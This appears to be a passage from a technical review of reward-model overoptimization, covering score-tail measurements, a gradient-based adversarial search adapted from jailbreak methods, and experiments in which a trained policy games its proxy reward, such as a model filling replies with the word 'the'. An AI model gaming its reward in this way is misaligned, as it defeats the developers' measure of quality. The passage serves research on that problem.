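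Starling's scores on the same kind of input are harder to interpret. The histogram leans slightly to the right, and the normal Q-Q plot bends upward, which rules out a normal tail but not an exponential one. Kwa and colleagues drew the exponential plot for the upper half of the scores and found it compatible with either a light or a heavy tail. The single outlier at the end is only weak evidence of a heavy tail.

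The remaining evidence is the Hill plot, where the estimate is near 0.20 at larger values of k. Taken at face value, this implies a power-law tail with ξ = 0.2, the tail index of a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and a KL penalty would then offer no guarantee. The plot is consistent with a light tail, as Kwa and colleagues say, because 30,000 exponential draws give an average Hill value of 0.18 at the top 300, but it is equally consistent with a heavy tail.

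The Hill value also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores, and Kwa and colleagues do not mention correcting for that. If the excesses over the threshold are exponential, adding the threshold to every score would lower a Hill value of 0.20 to about 0.11, and subtracting half the threshold would raise it to about 0.35. A value of 0.20 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the tail is light.

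The trend of the plot could in principle help distinguish exponential data from a power law. At the top 30 scores, the average estimate for exponential data has fallen to 0.13, while a power law with ξ = 0.2 would still average 0.20. But that gap is only about two standard errors, and the estimate is unstable in this part of the plot.

### Scores on written text

Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the 16,000 texts by Llama because they consider a chat model a more reasonable base policy than a random string generator. The histogram of these texts' scores has a longer tail on the low side, which does not matter for best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The normal Q-Q plot is roughly straight. The curve on the exponential plot bends downward, so the scores thin out faster than exponentially distributed scores would.

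This last plot is the paper's best evidence for a light tail. It uses text that a language model wrote, and moving the zero point of the scores doesn't change the plot's shape.

The Hill plot is evidence against power-law tails only. Kwa and colleagues reason that the Hill estimate should stabilize if the distribution is heavy-tailed, and since it never does, they see no evidence of a heavy tail. But the estimate never stabilizes for a log-normal sample either, and the log-normal is heavy-tailed.

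Zhou, who published five checks on tail estimates two years later, notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a generalized Pareto distribution nor tested whether an estimate stays stable as the threshold changes. They could have done both with the scores they already had. The top 5 percent of 16,000 texts gives 800 exceedances. If the scores are normal, the fitted ξ should be about −0.12 with a standard error of about 0.03, which puts it about four standard errors below zero. A Student-t tail with three degrees of freedom would give a clearly positive value. Above the 99th percentile, only 160 exceedances remain and the standard error grows to about 0.07, which is still small enough to distinguish the two cases.

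The sample also pools texts with 16,000 different openings, a weakness that a fit would not fix. Best-of-N compares replies to one prompt, and a reward model may have a light tail on most prompts and a heavy one on a few. Pooling could hide the heavy tails, because those few prompts would contribute only a handful of points. It can also make the tail look heavier than it is on most prompts, since a mixture of normal distributions with very different spreads has a heavier tail than most of its components.

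### Searching for extreme scores

Sampling is a slow way to find extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them directly. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find text that Starling scores highly. Other researchers had developed the method to find strings of characters that make a chat model ignore its safety training.

The method relies on the reward model being a smooth function of the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens. Its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the score would change if a different token were at a given position. The search uses this estimate to pick promising replacements, computes the actual score for a selection of them, keeps the best sequence and repeats. Gradients describe only small changes and swapping a token is a large one, so many of the predicted improvements are wrong, and the search can get stuck on a sequence that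 no single step improves.

Kwa and colleagues used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant by the company Haize Labs that replaces several tokens at once. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, with three candidate tokens per position. This took eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, and the sampling plots took another five.

The highest score the search found was 2.2377, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's ordinary text. The natural logarithm of this sequence's probability under Llama was −1339.70, or about −10.1 nats per token. Picking each token uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4 nats per token. Llama was therefore about as likely to write this sequence as any particular sequence of random tokens of the same length, and the sequence scored only modestly higher than usual.

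### What the best sequence costs in KL divergence

The heavy-tail theorem says that a policy can raise its average score almost for free by producing extreme outputs very rarely. To see whether the search had found anything that would allow this, Kwa and colleagues imagined a policy that behaves like Llama 99 percent of the time and outputs the best sequence x in the remaining 1 percent. If α is the share of outputs equal to x, and α is much larger than the probability q(x) that Llama gives it, the policy's KL divergence from Llama is close to

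α·log(α/q(x)) = α·(log α − log q(x)).

With α = 0.01 and log q(x) = −1339.70, this is 0.01 × (1339.70 − 4.61) ≈ 13.35 nats. The average score rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026.

The printed calculation has two sign errors. The paper has α(log α − 1339.70), which would make the divergence negative, and α(2.2377 − 0.3329), which equals 0.019. Its results, 13.35 nats and 0.02571, are still right if the ordinary scores average −0.3329 rather than +0.3329.

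A divergence of 13.35 nats is a lot to pay for 0.026. Best-of-N reaches the same divergence at

log N − (N − 1)/N = 13.35, so N ≈ 1.7 million.

If Starling's scores on Llama's text are normal, the best of 1.7 million replies scores about five standard deviations above the mean on average. For the 1 percent policy to match that average, its special sequence would have to score about 500 standard deviations above the mean.

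Using the sequence less often barely changes how many nats the policy needs for each unit of average score. It needs about 519 when the sequence appears in 1 percent of outputs and about 516 when it appears in one in a million. In the heavy-tailed case of the theorem, this ratio falls toward zero.

The calculation is somewhat biased against the attack because it considers only one exact string. There may be many variants with similar scores, and a policy could spread its 1 percent probability over all of them. But even if 10¹⁰⁰ equally improbable sequences scored as high as the best one, the required KL divergence would only fall to about 430 nats per unit.

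A more serious problem is that the search maximized the score alone, regardless of whether Llama might plausibly write the sequence, while the theorem is about scores that are high relative to the sequence's improbability. A fluent paragraph with a score of 2 would have been much more worrying than a string of noise with a score of 2.24. The search's failure to find a worrying string is only weak evidence that none exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, putting the number of possible token sequences at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ and writing that they cannot rule out rewards heavy-tailed enough to cause trouble in some situations.

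### Heavy-tailed errors made to order

Neither real reward model had a clearly heavy tail, so the measurements could not show what such a tail does in practice. In response to reviewers' comments, Kwa and colleagues added two experiments in which they built a heavy tail themselves.

In the first, they drew true quality V and error X independently from known distributions and applied best-of-N, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and the error, where its variance was finite, a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in ordinary scores reflected quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality rose steadily with N. In five of the six combinations with log-normal or Student-t errors, quality peaked when N was around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, they reported that it peaked only at around 100,000. Errors from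 a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, prevented any real improvement.

In the sixth case, anyone who stopped at N = 10,000 would have seen only improvement, even though the errors followed a power law.

In the second experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model of the same size stood in for true quality, and the proxy score was that model's score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later its replies consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score passed one billion. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, so the added error must have grown far faster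 than the word count.

This answers part of the objection that training might never find the policies in the theorem. Training did find such a policy here, although the error was easy to discover because the model could add one "the" at a time and be rewarded for each. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

### What the authors concede

The paper's claim about real reward models is a cautious one. Kwa and colleagues measured scores, and they take light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed errors, an inference that needs its own examination. Nothing in the experiment compares a score with the quality of the text. (Starling 7B-alpha is also among the 13 reward models that Gui and colleagues later checked against known answers.)

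They also had to reconcile their result with earlier experiments at OpenAI, in which optimizing against small reward models eventually made quality fall. According to their theorem, this should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They favour the explanation that the errors depend on quality, because pushing a reward model toward its largest errors may activate features that people dislike. In a footnote, they leave open two other possibilities: a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones do not.

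An earlier post on the work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, gave a simpler argument for light tails. It reported maximum scores below 100 for two reward models, with about 0.5 billion and about 7 billion parameters. That bound is weak evidence unless we know how widely ordinary scores vary. On Starling's scale, Llama's text averages −0.33 and a thousand rounds of search reached 2.24, so a score of 90 would suggest a heavy tail.

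The same post predicted that heavy tails would be more likely in open-ended tasks, especially those scored by real-world outcomes. In the comments, one of its writers also predicted that errors would generally be heavy-tailed, and more so than true quality. So the people who ran the test did not take its result as typical of future training.

A commenter argued that to learn a policy that exploits rare extreme scores, a training run would normally have to sample some of those outputs, and their scores would stand out as outliers. The writer agreed and changed a claim that such a policy could be "impossible" to distinguish from the base policy to "difficult". The remaining worry was about future methods in which people can't inspect the rewards so easily. For present methods, the scores that developers log during training may be a useful source of tail data, which the paper did not use.

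### Evidence from newer reward models

Both reward models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The test took 13 hours on one processor, so repeating it would take little compute, but nobody seems to have published a full repeat with newer models. There are some partial checks, mostly by researchers who needed an assumption about score distributions for some other purpose.

The closest work is by Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They wanted to predict the highest score among many samples from a small number of them, which requires a guess about the shape of the tail. They had a small Llama model complete two partial answers to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 5,000 times each. They scored the completions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model newer than Starling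 and about the same size, and compared the top 20 percent of the scores with the upper part of a normal distribution.

A straight line fit the Q-Q plot of the tail very well, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.996 for one partial answer and 0.999 for the other. R² tends to be high on any Q-Q plot because both axes are sorted. Even an exact exponential tail would score about 0.975 against a normal distribution cut off at its 80th percentile, but the measured values are clearly better than that. Li and colleagues also examined nine more partial answers by eye and saw the same pattern, even where the rest of the distribution was lopsided or had several peaks.

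This test is better than the original in one respect, because all 5,000 scores in a sample belong to continuations of the same text and so come from the distribution that best-of-N would draw on. But the evidence covers only one small writer model and one kind of problem, and it again concerns only scores.

*BEACON* (2025), which proposes a rule for when to stop drawing samples, plotted a Nemotron reward model's scores separately for correct and incorrect responses, and both groups looked roughly normal. Scores for some individual questions departed from this pattern, but the extreme values that concerned BEACON's developers were very low scores, which best-of-N discards.

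Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. To test their alternative to the KL penalty, they therefore had to create heavy tails, either by stretching the scores with an order-preserving power transformation or by adding heavy-tailed noise. Their introduction cites Kwa and colleagues for the claim that heavy tails arise in reward-model scores, but Kwa and colleagues' measurements found nearly the reverse.

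*Best-of-Tails* only seems to disagree, because its scores have a fixed maximum and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum. It reports Hill estimates for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, and describes them as ranging from light to heavy tails. A generalized Pareto fit to the same scores would give the same values with a minus sign, so the tails it calls heaviest are the ones with the most abrupt upper limit.

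With 1,024 responses, the method uses the top 32 scores, so each estimate has a standard error of about 18 percent. The estimates differed widely from prompt to prompt, which a single plot of 16,000 pooled texts could not have shown.

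## Why light-tailed scores do not show harmless errors

The measurements so far are of scores, but the theory is about errors. Light-tailed scores would show that a reward model is safe to optimize only if they implied light-tailed errors and those errors were harmless. The first condition usually holds, but light-tailed errors can still do harm when they depend on quality.

### From scores to errors

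Kwa and colleagues call light-tailed scores a strong indication of light-tailed errors. If X and V are independent, a short argument supports them. Let m be the median of V. A reply scores above x + m whenever its error exceeds x and its quality is at least m, so

P(S > x + m) ≥ ½ · P(X > x).

A heavy tail in the errors would therefore show up in the scores.

When quality is bounded, light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors, even if error and quality are not independent. If V lies between 0 and 1, then X lies between S − 1 and S, so the tails of X and S are the same apart from a shift of at most 1. This covers tasks where a reply is either right or wrong.

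Kwa and colleagues allow one exception, in which X and V are both heavy-tailed but cancel in the sum. The largest overestimates would have to fall on the worst replies, so that those replies get ordinary scores. The researchers consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice.

Elsewhere, however, the paper describes a design choice that could produce it. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a developer might clip the rewards of a stock-trading agent to the range from −1 to 1. A loss of 1,000 then gets a reward of −1, which is an error of 999. A strategy with a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 has an average reward of 0.98 and an average profit of about −9. The errors are as heavy-tailed as the losses, even though the rewards are bounded. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be a disastrous reply that the reward model scores the same as an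 ordinary bad one.

### Errors that depend on quality

Even if the errors are light-tailed, the outcome depends on how they relate to quality, and some kinds of dependence do little damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classes the case where quality and error are jointly normal as benign. The average error can then rise or fall with quality, but the spread of the errors is the same at every quality level. The average quality V of replies with score S = s is linear in s, with slope Cov(V, S)/Var(S). This slope has the same sign as the correlation between score and quality, so a reward model that is useful on typical replies is also useful on extreme ones.

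Heavy-tailed errors can do more harm when they depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example of the strong form in which a heavy-tailed error depends on quality. Quality follows an exponential distribution, so its worst possible value is 0, and average quality falls to 0 at extreme scores.

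Light-tailed errors can be unsafe even when they are unbiased, meaning that the average error is zero at every quality level. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Quality, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise.

As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the replies above it tends to 1, whereas they state that it tends to 0, the overall average. Nearly all extreme scores come from replies with quality between −1 and 1, because replies outside that band have no error to push their scores up. The errors are equally wide throughout the band, so a reply of quality 1 needs a smaller error to reach a given score than a reply of quality 0 does. With normal errors, this advantage grows with the score until nearly all the top replies have quality close to 1. The limit would be 0 only if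 the errors were widest at average quality alone.

The example still supports their point, because quality stays capped at 1, whereas independent errors would let it grow without limit. The result looks even worse at the scores that selection can reach. Average quality is about 0.9 at a score of 1.75 but only 0.29 at a score of 4, which one reply in 55 exceeds. It recovers to 0.56 at a score of 10, which about one reply in two million exceeds. If the error had variance 4 at every quality level, the averages at scores of 4 and 10 would be 0.8 and 2.

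### When bad replies have the widest errors

Gui and colleagues prove a general rule for normal errors whose standard deviation σ(v) depends on quality v, where quality is bounded. Apart from a constant, the log density of a score s at quality v is

−s²/(2σ²) + s·v/σ² − v²/(2σ²) − log σ.

For large s, the first term outweighs the rest, and it depends on v only through σ. The quality level with the widest errors therefore accounts for almost all extreme scores, and the average quality of the best-of-N winner approaches that level as N grows. If the errors are widest on replies of below-average quality, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking a reply at random. Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift".

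A small change to the earlier right-or-wrong example shows the effect. Half of the base policy's replies are correct (V = 1) and half are incorrect (V = 0). In one case all errors have standard deviation 1, and in the other, errors on incorrect replies have standard deviation 1.5.

| Score | Probability correct, equal errors | Probability correct, wider errors on incorrect replies | Replies scoring higher in the unequal case |
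|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1 in 390 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1 in 4,300 |

In the unequal case, the reward model still scores a random correct reply above a random incorrect one 71 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the errors are equal. The scores have a normal tail in both cases, so a survival plot or a fitted tail index would not show that the errors are unequal.

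Real errors may plausibly behave this way. Wrong answers range from obviously broken to thoroughly convincing, so their scores may vary more than those of right answers. Errors proportional to quality, as in S = V(1 + ε), have a similar effect when the worst quality is further from zero than the best. Best-of-N then converges on the worst replies as N grows. If the best and worst are equally far from zero, their errors are equally wide and best-of-N favors the better replies, for the same reason that the limit in the counterexample is 1.

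Gui and colleagues also simulated errors whose standard deviation changed exponentially with quality. They spread quality evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, and the standard deviation was about 7.4 times as large at one end of that range as at the other. They ran each version at six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, with N up to 512.

When errors were widest on the best replies, quality was highest at N = 512 in all six runs. When errors were widest on the worst replies, quality peaked and then fell in the four runs with correlations from 0.5 to 0.8, with peaks at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest fall was 1.94. Since quality cannot exceed 1.73, that run must have ended below 0, the average for random choice.

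In the run with a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked pairs of replies correctly 82.8 percent of the time, but quality fell by 0.6 between N = 32 and N = 512. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not declined by N = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually will.

For right-or-wrong tasks there is an exact formula that needs no assumption about errors at all. If p₁ and p₀ are the score densities of correct and incorrect replies, then

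odds of being correct at score s = (overall odds) × p₁(s)/p₀(s).

A plot of all scores shows only the sum of the densities for correct and incorrect replies, each weighted by how common those replies are, and many different pairs of densities have the same sum. Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" in the table's unequal case would leave the plot unchanged, but every high score would then be evidence of a correct reply. This is why Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores predicted failures poorly on real data.

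### The overoptimization puzzle

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the OpenAI experiments that Kwa and colleagues had to reconcile with their theorem, in which quality rose and then fell. They had already noticed that independent normal noise should not cause this. If V and X are independent and normal, then

E[V | S = s] = E[V] + (s − E[S]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

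If the two variances are equal, for example, each extra point of score adds half a point of quality on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides noise was involved.

Gui and colleagues later showed that if errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, average quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. For every other smooth error density, some mix of two quality levels makes average quality fall over some range of scores.

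Kwa and colleagues favour dependence over undetected heavy tails as the explanation. They suggest that designers might try to build reward models whose errors are independent of human preferences, so that the highest-scoring replies are no worse than others. A fall in quality below the base policy's average would support their explanation, since independent errors cannot cause one.

At least in best-of-N, errors can also do harm when they are light-tailed and independent of quality but fail the concavity condition. Suppose half of all replies are correct and, regardless of quality, 99 percent of errors come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the other 1 percent from one with standard deviation 5. A reply with a score of 3.5 is correct with probability 0.92, but at a score of 6 the probability is only 0.56, because almost every reply that scores so high has an error from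 the wider distribution. The probability that the best-of-N winner is correct drops from about 0.86 at N = 50 to about 0.61 at N = 1,000.

The tail is still normal, so the probability rises again, but it is only 0.77 at a score of 30, far beyond what selection would reach. This explanation doesn't apply to a policy that exactly maximizes the score minus a KL penalty, because if errors are independent of quality, the policy's quality rises steadily as the penalty weakens. Even so, a decline in a best-of-N experiment does not by itself show that errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality.

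### The scale of a score

All of these arguments assume that S and V are on the same scale, but a reward model's training fixes the scale only loosely. Each comparison involves two replies to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change any predicted preference.

Pooling scores from many prompts makes the tail depend partly on these arbitrary constants. If the scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the constants have a standard deviation of 3, the constants account for 90 percent of the variance of the pooled scores. The highest pooled scores then come mainly from prompts with large constants. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's replies averaged 0. This makes reward models easier to compare but does not remove the differences between prompts.

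Applying an increasing function to the scores can also change their tail, but best-of-N still selects the same responses. For example, a developer could sort the scores and replace each one with the value at the same rank in a normal distribution. The new scores would pass every test for a light tail, but the safety of best-of-N would not change.

This is consistent with the theorems in which the limit of best-of-N depends on the tail of the errors, because those theorems also require errors that are independent of quality, and stretching the scores generally destroys that independence. If S = V + X, where the error X is normal and independent of the quality V, then e^S ranks all replies in the same order as S and has a much heavier tail, but the difference between e^S and V depends on V. The tail of the errors therefore predicts the outcome only on a scale where the errors are independent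 of quality, and a given reward model may have no such scale. The ratio p₁/p₀ avoids this problem because stretching changes both densities by the same factor.

In reinforcement learning the scale does matter, because training raises the average score. The Bradley–Terry model provides a natural scale, on which a difference of 10 means odds of 22,000 to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, and 12 means odds of 160,000 to 1. But no practical number of human comparisons could tell these odds apart, so the spacing of scores far out in the tail depends on how the network extrapolates.

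Developers can also change the scale on purpose. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to the range from −1 to 1. Kwa and colleagues note this practice and consider it acceptable when the reward isn't exactly the intended one. But when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as in the trading example, clipping can cause unintended behaviour.

### Choosing a selection rule from the score tail

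*Best-of-Tails*, a selection method that researchers at JPMorganChase published in March 2026, uses the tail of the scores directly. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and models the gap between a reward r and the ceiling as

P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ),

with a separate κ for each prompt. If this held over the whole range, about one reply in 1,000 would score above 0.5 when κ = 0.1, half would when κ = 1, and 93 percent would when κ = 10. A large κ is what the paper calls a heavy tail.

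This is a different property from heavy-tailed error. If the base policy answers an easy prompt well almost every time and the reward model scores the replies perfectly, κ is large even though every error is zero. The estimate also depends on where the developer puts the ceiling, since raw reward-model scores don't have one. Rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 have κ = 1. If the developer doubles the assumed maximum, the same rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 0.5, and the estimate from the top 32 of 1,024 replies drops to about 0.015.

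The method draws one of the N replies at random, with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ is a setting that controls how strongly rewards count. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the top rewards. At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which favours them only mildly. *Best-of-Tails* sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is usually the median κ over all prompts, so α is larger and selection more cautious when many rewards are near the ceiling. With λ = 0.01, a reply with reward 1 is 22,000 times as likely to win as one with reward 0.9 when α is close to 1. It is 1.2 times as likely when α = 1.5, the value for a median prompt, and 1.1 times as likely when α = 2. The typical prompt is thus much closer to the cautious extreme than the midpoint value of α suggests.

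The paper tests this on two sets of mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions in college mathematics and chemistry. Three small language models wrote the replies, four reward models scored them, and N went up to 1,024. As N grew, best-of-N accuracy often peaked and then declined, even though the proxy score kept rising. The fixed cautious rule (α = 2) avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule generally reached higher accuracy than the cautious one without declining. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, where a larger reward model's score was used in place of true quality.

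The adaptive rule's advantage varied with the combination of models and task. The rule beat all the others for Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on competition mathematics. It tied with best-of-N in one multiple-choice setting and with the cautious rule in one setting with grade-school problems.

These results support adjusting the strength of selection for each prompt. They provide little evidence about error tails, since the paper does not check whether prompts with a large κ have larger errors. Its theoretical bound uses only the average size of a prompt's errors, which would not distinguish light tails from heavy ones. The experiments compare the adaptive rule only with plain best-of-N and the two extremes of α, so a fixed α in between might have done as well. The paper acknowledges that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 replies and can be inaccurate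 when rewards have several peaks.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A tail index describes how large errors get, but the size of an error does not determine its effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examined which errors matter in policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the logit of each reply (the number that sets its probability) at the rate

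π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the reply's current probability and r(y) its proxy reward. Common replies with above-average rewards gain fastest.

Suppose a policy gives an excellent reply (true reward 1) 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 50 percent of the time and a bad one (−1) 49 percent of the time. The average reward is −0.08. The rate is 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011 for the excellent reply and 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the mediocre one, so the policy initially moves toward the mediocre reply. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the excellent reply gains. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the excellent reply is rare enough at the start. They sort errors as follows.

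| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| Very high score for a bad reply | Harmful: the policy may settle on the bad reply |
| Middling score for a bad but common reply | Harmful: training can stall there |
| Wrong score below the initial average score | Benign, unless the reply is the best one |
| Wrong score for a reply that the policy almost never gives | Benign |
| Low score for a mediocre but common reply | Beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck |

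The benign effect of errors on rare replies doesn't remove the worry about heavy tails, even though extreme errors are rare by definition. Shang and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, which excludes heavy tails. Their guarantee also weakens as errors get larger, and exponentially fast as training gets longer. It doesn't cover a reply with a probability of one in a million and an error of a million. The proofs also use a much simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

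Shang and colleagues observed the predicted stalling in a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. In some runs, meeting each constraint earned half the reward, while in others only responses that met both earned anything. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the half rewards could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both.

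They also used the categories to adjust ranking accuracy, the standard measure of a reward model. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected reply scores below the policy's average score. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, and used another reward model to measure the true improvement. The adjusted accuracy was usually better than the standard one at predicting which reward model would lead to the largest improvement. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to replies that the policy rarely produces did not consistently help.

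## Measuring errors against a larger gold reward model

To measure errors instead of scores, a researcher needs a value of V for every output, including the thousands that best-of-N discards. People can't grade that many. In their 2022 experiments at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used a second, larger reward model instead of people, and many later studies of overoptimization do the same. This gives an error for every output, but researchers have mostly used it to plot average quality, and nobody appears to have fitted a tail to the errors.

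### How the design works

The researcher picks a large reward model, the gold model, and treats its scores as the truth. A policy generates pairs of replies to many prompts, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. The researcher then trains smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels as they would on human ones. The policy generates new replies, and the gold model and each proxy score them. After the scores are put on the same scale, the error is the proxy's score minus the gold score.

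Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they kept 10% of these for testing. They shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero. They then scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

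The paper prints the winning replies to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for a proxy with 12 million parameters. The last column here is the proxy score minus the gold score.

| N | Winning reply, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
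| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The correct answer is selected at N = 10, but at larger N it is replaced by a reply about a tornado, which has the largest error in the table. Results for a single question are this erratic, so the published curves average over many questions.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the averages well, with R(d) as the gain in gold score:

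best-of-N: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running an experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so the formula's agreement with the later data was a true prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the paper tested extrapolated worse.

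They interpret α as a measure of ordinary noise. For N between 2 and 60,000, the best of N normal draws is on average between 1.28·d and 1.35·d standard deviations above the mean. If proxy and gold scores were jointly normal with correlation ρ, the average gold score would therefore rise almost linearly with d, with a slope of about 1.3ρ. On this reading, the amount by which α falls below the proxy curve's slope measures how much selection favors responses whose errors happen to raise their proxy scores.

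The constant β makes the curve bend down. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Neither α nor β is a tail index, and a positive β could come from either heavy-tailed errors or light-tailed errors that depend on quality.

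The proxy's own curve is more informative about tails. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, the average highest score rises by a factor of 1.3 if scores are normal, 1.6 if they are exponential and about 4 if they follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well, but they describe them as slightly concave in d and eventually close to linear, which is roughly what normally distributed scores would produce. Each maximum is taken over replies to a single prompt, so differences between prompts can't distort it the way they distort a pooled sample. Heavy tails on a minority of prompts would probably have shown up too. If one prompt in ten had Student-t scores and the rest had normal scores of the same scale, the average maximum would more than double over that range.

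This adds to the evidence for light-tailed scores, from older and mostly smaller reward models than the two Kwa and colleagues tested. Quality still fell in these experiments, which makes the puzzle harder to resolve.

### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for such a rule using a much larger gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons. For testing, it wrote 8,192 replies to each of 128 other prompts.

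For each proxy they found the N, up to 8,192, at which the average gold score was highest. With M comparisons in the training data, this peak gain followed

peak gain ≈ a + b·√(log M)

closely. Over ten proxies of the smallest size, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, R² was 0.992. It was 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for one in M. In all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, R² for the √(log M) curve lay between 0.947 and 0.992, with the lower values coming from noisy labels. A 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40 percent, so more comparisons help, but slowly.

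The formula came from a simple model in which the quality of each possible response is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a new prompt. About any other response the data give no information, so its expected quality is just the average. The most that anyone can gain is thus roughly the best of 2pM normal draws, and the exact bound, which also includes a KL limit of K nats, is

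gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and proxy that come within a constant factor of it. They conclude that developers should increase the budget K at the same rate as log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

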